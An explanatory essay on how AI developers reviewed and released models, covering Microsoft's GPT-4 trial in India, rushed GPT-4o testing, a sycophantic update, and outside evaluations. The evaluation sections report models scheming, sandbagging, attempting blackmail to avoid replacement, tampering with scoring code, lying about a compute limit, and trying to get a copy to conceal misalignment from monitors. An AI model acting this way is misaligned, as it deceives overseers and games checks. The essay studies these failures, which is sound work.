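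The account also reflects badly on OpenAI, whose representatives sat on the joint board and, if Kokotajlo is right, let the rollout continue after they learned of the breach. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Kokotajlo and Hilton had both signed an open letter criticising AI companies' secrecy, and Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him. Microsoft's confirmation removes most of the doubt about the trial itself, but the claim that the board then did nothing still depends on the accounts of former employees.

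The known harm was small, but the trial exposed a basic weakness in the review. The board could examine a model only if one of the companies submitted it. Microsoft had the model and the computers to run it, and evidently could release it to users without anyone's approval.

### What OpenAI's directors knew

The joint safety board was a working committee, and OpenAI's side of it was under the authority of the OpenAI non-profit's board of directors. The directors controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, which gave them more formal power than anyone else involved, but they seem to have been among the last to hear about the trial.

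Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had been a director since 2018, learned of the trial informally from an employee after a board meeting, according to Madhyamam. Altman had attended the meeting without mentioning it. Windows Central gives a similar account and adds that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. If Microsoft really had kept the trial from OpenAI's leadership, Altman may not have known about it, although the employee did.

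The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Altman told the directors the joint safety board had approved three planned additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, asked to see the approvals and found only one. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which left them unable to judge how well those processes worked. She also said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Microsoft's executives had watched a demonstration of the more powerful GPT-4 at least two months before that launch.

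The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They reinstated him within days, after protests from staff and investors, and Toner and McCauley left the board. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a TechCrunch article from May 2026, calls the Indian deployment one of the warning signs that led to the dismissal. OpenAI has said that safety was not the reason. Its new chairman, Bret Taylor, pointed to an outside law firm's review, which found that the dismissal had not rested on concerns about product safety or security. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Toner's complaint was that the directors could not find out whether the company had followed its safety procedures, and a director can object to that without believing that any particular model is dangerous.

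Fortune (2026) reports that jurors in Musk's lawsuit heard from both Toner and McCauley. In her recorded testimony, McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She explained that the non-profit's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, but worked only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, described a similar problem below board level. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely said that it needed none. This may well be the episode Murati described.

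David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a non-profit's directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour and had asked him to assume the facts on which he based his opinion. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he knew nothing about AI technology, but his argument does not require such knowledge. If a chief executive can skip a review and be excused because nothing went wrong, the review does not constrain anyone. The same reasoning, that nothing had gone wrong, led NASA to accept a little more O-ring damage after each successful flight.

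The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding as a charity, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled Murati or whether the Indian trial broke the rules.

### Whether an investor should take part

The best argument for Microsoft's presence is that GPT-4 might not have existed without the company. OpenAI's lawyers pressed this point in court with Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI. They asked whether she understood that developing AI took enormous computing power, such as Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said that OpenAI's mission did not necessarily. The lawyers also put to Schizer that the non-profit's stake in the business was now worth about $200 billion.

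That is a good reason to have an investor, but a weaker reason to show the investor's executives the model early, since a company can raise money by showing investors finished results. Microsoft would reply, with some justification, that nobody commits $10 billion based on a written summary.

Microsoft could also offer a second review by people who did not work for OpenAI. Since 2018 it had had its own AI Red Team, which it describes as independent of the groups that build models and products. Its staff could test GPT-4 inside Bing, with the search results and filters that users would encounter. OpenAI's tests of the model alone could not reproduce those conditions. Few outside evaluators had comparable resources.

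Microsoft also had a reputation to lose. Sydney was its product, so the front-page coverage embarrassed Microsoft, and both companies hurried to reassure the public. Microsoft limited how many messages a user could exchange with Bing in one session, because long conversations tended to drift. A purely financial backer would have had less to fix and less reason to hurry. But this sort of accountability takes effect after the public has found the fault, which could be too late for a more dangerous model.

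However, Microsoft also had an interest in shipping, having invested partly because it was behind Google. A reviewer who is waiting for the product has a reason to read ambiguous evidence generously. Microsoft reportedly went ahead with both the Indian trial and the Bing launch against OpenAI's advice, and it reportedly skipped the review for the Indian trial.

The objection is much stronger against Microsoft's executives than against its testers. The record contains no evidence that the AI Red Team did poor work or that OpenAI would have been better off without it. The trouble came from people who had a product to launch and could run the model before the joint board had ruled on it. Requiring both companies to sign off before either gave users access to a model would have kept the benefit of a second reviewer. The companies already had a rule and it had not been enough, so the new one would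 also have needed a technical lock, such as OpenAI keeping control of the access keys.

Microsoft also had influence over who would supervise OpenAI. In November 2023 Nadella, Scott and Smith discussed candidates for a new OpenAI board in a text thread with Altman, whom the old board had just dismissed. GeekWire, citing the unredacted messages, reports that Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Discussing candidates is not the same as appointing them, and an investor with billions at stake would naturally want a say. But Microsoft had run the Indian trial, which the departing directors had counted among their reasons for distrust.

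## GPT-4o: a launch date set before the tests, and testers overruled

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and sound, on May 13, 2024. In April 2025 it released an update and withdrew it within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's own testers examined both versions before release, whereas Microsoft had reportedly bypassed the joint safety board when it tried GPT-4 on Bing users in India. The testers had about a week to test the 2024 version for catastrophic risks. Some of them warned that the 2025 version seemed wrong, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

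### A week of tests before a fixed date

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework it had adopted in 2023. The version then in force covered four dangers: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, the ability to act autonomously, and persuasion, meaning how well a model can change people's opinions. OpenAI rated each one low, medium, high or critical, and could release a model only if every rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place.

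In a July 2024 article, reprinted in the Sun Journal, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed this work into a single week to meet a date that OpenAI's leaders had chosen. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Post. Many employees expected the model to pass but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new protocol as an afterthought.

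*Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reports, from its own sources, that the safety teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. OpenAI knew that Google would present new AI features at its developer conference on May 14, and scheduled its own event for the day before. The safety teams begged Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, over the objections of commercial staff, but this time she told them the date could not change.

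A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave the Post a fuller defence than the company's official one. He said a week had been enough to complete them, though the timing was "squeezed". He had anticipated the problem in April and agreed with Murati and other leaders that, if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start testing as soon as it received the model. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results.

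OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She also said OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published in August, supports this. OpenAI released the model with text output first and kept testing its speech. Outside red teamers worked in four phases from early March to late June, beginning with 10 people on early snapshots and ending with 65 who held live spoken conversations with near-final versions in the phone app. The OECD's figure of more than 100 outside red teamers therefore includes work that continued for about six weeks after the public launch.

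Two specialist evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, tested GPT-4o after the text launch. METR tested how well it could carry out long tasks on its own, and Apollo Research looked for the abilities it would need for scheming. Neither found a reason for alarm. OpenAI fairly described their work as an additional layer of validation, but their findings could not have affected the decision to launch on May 13.

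### What the testers could still change

The fallback plan was a sensible precaution. Without it, an alarming result would have forced OpenAI to choose between a public embarrassment and a dangerous launch, and the testers would have been under great pressure to find the result less alarming. But the plan also kept the May 13 launch date. Safety staff could change which version of GPT-4o the company released that day, but they apparently couldn't delay the release.

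The plan was also much better suited to an alarming result than to an unclear one. When testers get a strange score, they normally rerun the test, check it for faults, or ask an expert to try another approach, which takes days. If the launch date cannot move, they must either call the result alarming before they understand it or let it pass. The Safety Advisory Group had the same problem and even less time.

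This seems to have mattered for the persuasion rating. In the text tests, OpenAI measured how far GPT-4o's articles and chatbots shifted people's opinions on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. That put it just inside the medium category under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance. A source told Kahn and colleagues that the company had not entirely finished or verified its safety testing at launch, and that a safety researcher later found GPT-4o might belong in the high category. A high rating would have barred OpenAI from releasing the model without further safeguards.

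OpenAI replied that the later, higher ratings came from a flaw in the tests. It may well be right, since a model that barely reached medium in one study would not obviously reach high in another. But its staff had to settle the question after the model was public. The company also cited the hundreds of millions of people who had used GPT-4o safely. That is weak evidence about persuasion, because people misled by a chatbot may not know it and so have no reason to complain.

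OpenAI denies that Google's conference set the schedule and says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. This is hard to reconcile with its preparedness representative's account that he knew in April that time would be tight and planned around it. Setting a launch date in advance is reasonable as long as test results can change it. Companies need dates, testers can nearly always use another week, and knowing the date helped the team book its evaluators. Murati had previously been willing to delay a launch for safety staff, but once she refused, they had no formal power to delay one themselves.

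### The promise of more time

On May 21, eight days after the launch, OpenAI (2024) told an international AI summit in Seoul that it would need to add time for safety testing before major launches. Held repeated the commitment in July. The preparedness representative said the team had concluded, "Let's not do it again."

The next important launch was o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, which came out in a "preview" version in September 2024. Kahn and colleagues report that Altman had pushed for a release almost as soon as training ended, largely to impress investors in a funding round. Many of the teams under Murati thought the model was not ready, and some staff thought it was not safe enough, but Altman went ahead. Staff were still refining the model's answers after the release, although this work is normally done before.

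Two members of the OpenAI board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, defended the o1 launch, saying that it had demonstrated "rigorous evaluations" and that OpenAI had delivered the model safely. The objections suggest that OpenAI's leadership still set the date and that staff still had to argue against it. But they came from anonymous sources and mixed safety concerns with ordinary complaints about an unfinished product, so they do not prove that OpenAI skipped a test.

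By April 2025 the promise looked weaker. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, to examine its most powerful new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Automated tests had improved since then and could do in hours what once took people weeks, but one tester of the new models still called the shorter schedule reckless.

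### An update that users liked

The April 2025 update was a smaller decision than either launch. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each meant to improve its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this one went wrong. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice.

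OpenAI makes such updates partly through reinforcement learning, in which each answer's score combines several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, the company added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, so this signal probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

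OpenAI then reviewed the combined model in four ways. Staff ran automated tests of its abilities and manner, and safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users. Experienced model designers talked with it at length, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Finally, the company gave the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test, so that staff could compare their reactions with everyone else's.

The automated tests and the A/B test looked good, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although avoiding it was one of OpenAI's published rules for its models and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The testers' impressions were therefore the only reason to hold back the update. OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

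The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes more serious cases where the model endorsed harmful statements. On Sunday night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

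### Who weighed the warning

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and reported much of what the post-mortem had left out. Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

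Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He had previously worked in product jobs at Dropbox and Instacart. In early 2023 OpenAI had begun tracking how often people used ChatGPT, which he said was controversial among its researchers. By April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. A team called Model Behavior, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check. Its members thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. The reporters write that "performance metrics won out over vibes", but do not name the person who made the decision.

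The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a channel on Slack, the company's internal chat system, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the testers discussed sycophancy among themselves but the people deciding heard only that the model felt off. The employees' account is more specific, and it makes the decision harder to excuse.

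### Judgement against a metric

There is a reasonable case for trusting the numbers. A few designers with particular tastes may dislike a change that most users would welcome. A company that stopped for every vague misgiving would release very little. The A/B test also involved many more people than the vibe check, and it tested the model in ordinary use.

But users' approval could not settle this question, because a flattering model was about as likely to please the people in the A/B test as a better one. OpenAI had made this problem worse by training the model on thumbs-up ratings and then counting such ratings again in the A/B test. The testers' unease was imprecise, but they were more likely to feel it if something was wrong, so it was at least some evidence of a problem. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) similarly wrote on the day of the post-mortem that the biggest miss was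 letting the automated tests and A/B results override the vibe checks.

The return rate had the same weakness, and OpenAI had some reason to know it. In the autumn of 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so the study does not show that it caused their problems, but it does mean that a rise in daily use could be a bad sign.

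OpenAI could also have delayed HH to test it further. The complaint "Too eager to continue, too much praise" was specific enough to test. Staff could have given the model a set of bad ideas and counted how often it approved of them. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own. NASA managers had also asked Roger Boisjoly for a number, but they asked on the night before a launch, when he had no way to produce one. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it beforehand, so a delay of a week or two would have done the company very little harm.

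More time would have helped the testers of May 2024, who had not finished checking their results. It would have helped the Model Behavior team much less in 2025, because that team had already found the fault. It needed its objection to count against a favourable metric, or at least to trigger another test before the launch. A company that gives testers more time but no stronger say may therefore repeat the mistake of 2025, and a stronger say may not help if, as in 2024, testers have no firm results by the deadline.

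OpenAI could also partly undo the 2025 decision by restoring a version from late March, known internally as GG, but GG was sycophantic as well. Altman posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of a problem that lasted through the spring and summer.

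### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised better training and wider user testing. In a longer post-mortem on May 2, which addressed the launch decision, OpenAI said it would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block one. It committed to block launches on qualitative evidence "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early "alpha" phase for volunteers.

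These commitments filled a gap in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had revised the framework days before the update, and Fortune (2025) reported that the new version dropped persuasion from its list of dangers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that it also no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Neither change explains the failure in April. The old persuasion test measured whether a model could change people's political opinions, and a sycophantic model mostly agrees with the opinions they already have.

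GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. This is good evidence that OpenAI took the fault seriously once the public had found it.

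It is less clear that the company now decides differently. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that users were not connecting with the safer model. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT as competition from Google grew. According to Inside Telecom's *OpenAI Races Ahead in a Code Red Push for GPT-5.2*, staff worried about again relying more heavily on user feedback because of how it had affected earlier versions.

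OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that month. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* mentions reports that some employees had asked for a delay to improve the model. An OpenAI executive told Fortune (2025) that the model had been in development for many months and that the code red was not the reason it came out that week. The company had also given it to "Alpha customers" for testing, which resembles the early phase it had promised in May. Because the employees reportedly wanted a better product, their request is not evidence that OpenAI skipped a safety review. But as with GPT-4o and o1, staff asked for more time while a rival was gaining, and the launch went ahead.

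The best sign that OpenAI has changed is its pause over Astra in August 2026, when it acted on a doubt, as it could have done with HH. But the doubt about Astra concerned a written threshold, and OpenAI has no such threshold for a model that just feels wrong to its testers.

Lawsuits have since challenged both GPT-4o decisions. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that the company brought forward the 2024 launch to beat Google and made proper testing impossible (Fox Business, *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*). Eight more states sued in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes claims that OpenAI tested too little between releases and used sycophancy to keep people engaged.

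These complaints add less evidence than their number suggests. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law, 2026), a private suit, alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team on GPT-4o. For its account of the launch, it cites the same remark about the party that the Post had published. The press reports said that Murati refused the extra time, and said only that OpenAI's leaders had set the date. A separate inquiry may be more informative. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general have subpoenaed OpenAI, with demands that cover sycophancy and the company's safety policies. Internal records could show who approved HH and how much of the Model Behavior team's warning that person had heard.

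## Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI o3: what outside evaluators found and what followed

OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length and uses tools, in April 2025, the same month it launched the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, in May. Both developers gave outside evaluators early versions. Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy the version it had tested, and METR said it had little time to test o3.

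These evaluators used an interface to send tasks to the model from their own computers and recorded what it did, while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. Evaluators can learn a lot this way about how a model behaves in a given situation, but they can't find out how it was trained or how the developer's staff are using it unless the developer tells them.

### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

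Anthropic hired Apollo Research to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that Apollo tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage, examining whether the model could undermine its developers and how readily it would do so. Most of the tests used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell the model to pursue some goal "at any cost".

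The snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-propagating computer worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo questioned it afterwards. It could also deliberately underperform when it found that a high score would lead to its withdrawal.

Apollo thought the sabotage attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot could not cause a catastrophe. The snapshot was worse than two older Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems. But Apollo advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally" because of how often it schemed when deception was useful.

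Anthropic replied that its own staff had seen much the same thing. It attributed most of the problem to a simpler fault: the snapshot obeyed harmful system prompts. In Anthropic's tests, early versions would plan terrorist attacks or search online for weapons-grade nuclear material if the system prompt encouraged it. While investigating, staff found they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They restored it and made several other changes to the training, because they did not think the omission was the only cause.

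This explanation is plausible because Apollo's prompts encouraged scheming, and a model that goes along with almost any prompt would do badly on them. But Anthropic said only that the fault "largely but not entirely" explained the findings, and it called the increase over its previous model highly concerning.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It relied instead on similar scenarios in its own automated audits and concluded that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. Some of Anthropic's other results fit that conclusion poorly. In one fictional scenario, the model learned that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of trials even when the replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the only alternative was to accept replacement, and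 it found such extreme behaviour rare elsewhere, but the model still attempted blackmail more often than earlier Claude models did. Anthropic (2025) later published a pilot report on sabotage risk with an appendix on an Apollo evaluation, so Apollo may have tested the model again after its release.

### Whether the advice changed the decision

Anthropic did not release the snapshot Apollo warned about, so in a literal sense it followed half of the advice. But developers normally keep training an early snapshot, and Anthropic already knew about the problem. In its account, Anthropic does not credit Apollo with any particular change to the model or say that the advice delayed the launch.

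The other half concerned internal use, which is less well documented. Anthropic says it reviewed how people used the model in internal and external pilots, so some version was in use before release. It does not say whether the pilots included the snapshot Apollo tested, or whether anyone restricted that snapshot afterwards.

Anthropic's release process did not require it to answer Apollo. Under the policy of the time, tests for dangerous abilities in weapons, cyberattack and autonomy determined which safeguards a model needed. One internal team wrote up the results, another criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safeguards to apply. They chose stricter ones for Claude Opus 4 because they could not rule out that it would help someone build a weapon. Apollo's findings appeared in a separate alignment assessment, Anthropic's first. Anthropic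 could release the model without Apollo withdrawing its objection, unlike NASA, which had needed Thiokol to withdraw its objection before the Challenger launch.

Anthropic deserves credit for printing the advice in Apollo's own words, since few people outside the company would otherwise have known of it. The weak point is that an outside evaluator measured the fault, but Anthropic alone certified that it was fixed. Apollo had already built the tests, so rerunning them on the final model would have taken much less work than the first round. A good result would have supported Anthropic's explanation better than any statement from the company could.

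### The dispute over o3

On April 10, 2025, six days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had shortened its tests. The newspaper had spoken to eight people, some staff and some outside testers, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a reposted article. Windows Central reported that one person involved with o3 said testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less, and warned of a "recipe for disaster".

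The complaints were about the method as well as the time. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says that OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models on specialised data to test how far someone could misuse them, for example to develop biological weapons, but had done so only with older, less capable models. Testers also worked on checkpoints rather than the version released to the public, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

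OpenAI answered that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The company also said that no common standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson referred it to the new version of the Preparedness Framework.

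When o3 came out, METR said that its evaluation took place "in a relatively short time" and used only simple scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent), as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected more effort to bring out better performance.

In its o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) reports that METR worked for 15 days, whereas METR wrote of "only three weeks". The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days. Both are longer than the "less than a week" in press reports, but testers may have had different amounts of time. Outside evaluators received early checkpoints as well as the final candidate, which may have arrived very late.

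In those weeks, METR estimated that o3 could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, with a 50% success rate. This was beyond any public model and above METR's own projection. The model cheated in roughly 1% of attempts. One task was to make a piece of code run faster, and in 5 of 24 trials o3 tampered with the scoring program, for instance by replacing the functions that measured time. Apollo also tested o3, giving it a budget of 100 computing credits and telling it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original one.

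Neither evaluator thought o3 was likely to cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had found it below the High threshold in every category, so the evaluators' findings never put the launch in doubt. METR also repeated its earlier view that testing just before release is not enough, a problem that a better scaffold or two more weeks would not have solved.

In their defence, OpenAI said that a checkpoint is a good guide to the final model, while Anthropic said that its early snapshot was a poor guide because staff had since fixed the model's problems. Both may have been right about their own models, but an outsider can tell only by testing the final version, and Apollo's results on Claude Opus 4 covered only the early snapshot.

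### How much time evaluators get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the access periods that developers and evaluators had published. An AI model did most of the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The o3 entry matches OpenAI's system card, but the others are best read as approximate.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Published period |
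|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week |
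| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo Research | First checkpoint 12 days before release |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

In these figures, METR's testing time fell sharply between GPT-4 and o1 but later rose. METR had more time with o3 than with OpenAI's two previous major models, even while the press was reporting cuts, and it had longer still with GPT-5. Many other models had outside tests of unknown length, so the overall trend could be better or worse.

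The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Only GPT-5's evaluation came close to that. METR first received the model 20 business days before its release, but worked on it for three weeks and delivered preliminary results after 22 calendar days.

Apollo had too little time to assess Claude Opus 4.6. It received a second checkpoint two days after the first, decided that the experiments it needed would take a long time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model anyway. Apollo's decision to decline was more honest than offering a weak reassurance, but it left a leading model without a verdict from the evaluator best placed to look for scheming.

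By July 2026 some testers were again complaining that they got days instead of weeks to test a model, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on use, and ran out of capacity before finishing a large test. Money was also a problem. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a harder test of hacking ability would require him to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

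### More access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but no reliable measurement

In June 2026, METR had much better access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than the first outside testers had to GPT-4. According to METR (2026), it had access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. OpenAI also supplied a guide to its own agent software and answered written questions about risk, but METR still could not say how capable the model was.

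METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

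The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. If it marked those attempts as failures, as it normally does, the time horizon was about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end being more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. Cheating had been a much smaller problem with o3 fourteen months earlier, when it occurred in around 1% of attempts and METR could score those as zero.

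More days would have solved this only if METR had used them to build new tasks. OpenAI's own tests had a related difficulty. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, in a set of alignment tests, the model reasoned about how it was being tested or scored more often than its predecessor did, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is reasonable, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own numbers.

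METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving inside the company. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thought that since the monitoring had caught these incidents, it would probably catch something worse. That inference is weaker for a model that successfully hides its misconduct. METR warned that if future models seemed to misbehave less, they might have learned to evade the monitors. It said nobody could settle this question with tests before release, because settling it required deep access to a company's internal systems. In September 2026, developers began promising outside evaluators such access from inside the company.

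### Testing by permission

No developer had to let METR or Apollo test these models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for the leading developers, says outside assessment can complement internal teams' work "where appropriate". The developer decides when it is appropriate and which evaluator gets which version. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed the short access periods and limited connections to that dependence.

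The contracts also give the developer some control over publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces some of the terms. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements and must submit their work for written approval before publishing it. OpenAI's confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything testers learn by using them. If an evaluator found a model too dangerous and OpenAI never released it for that reason, the evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to disclose the finding.

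OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential material, and it says it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

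There is no evidence here that OpenAI suppressed a finding. Depending on developers for access would more likely affect what evaluators ask for or how bluntly they write, and outsiders can hardly observe either. Evaluators have some leverage, because a developer that wants to cite METR in a system card needs METR to agree to the work, and shutting out a respected evaluator would attract attention. But there are only a few frontier developers, so an evaluator that loses access to one loses a large part of its field.

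An evaluator with access and permission to publish still cannot make the company respond. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published at Harvard in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. This standard is demanding because a company may fix a fault quietly or describe the fix as its own idea, and Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4 shows how hard it can be to apportion credit. The 86% figure therefore means that the public usually cannot find out whether companies acted on serious warnings, not that companies ignored 86% of them.

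### The companies' reasons for control

Developers have good reasons to be selective about who tests their models, and the most serious is security. Useful tests of biological or hacking ability often require a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests. A leaked password to that version could lead to real damage, so companies have reason not to offer access to anyone who asks. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risk, had this kind of access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the system's biological filters switched off.

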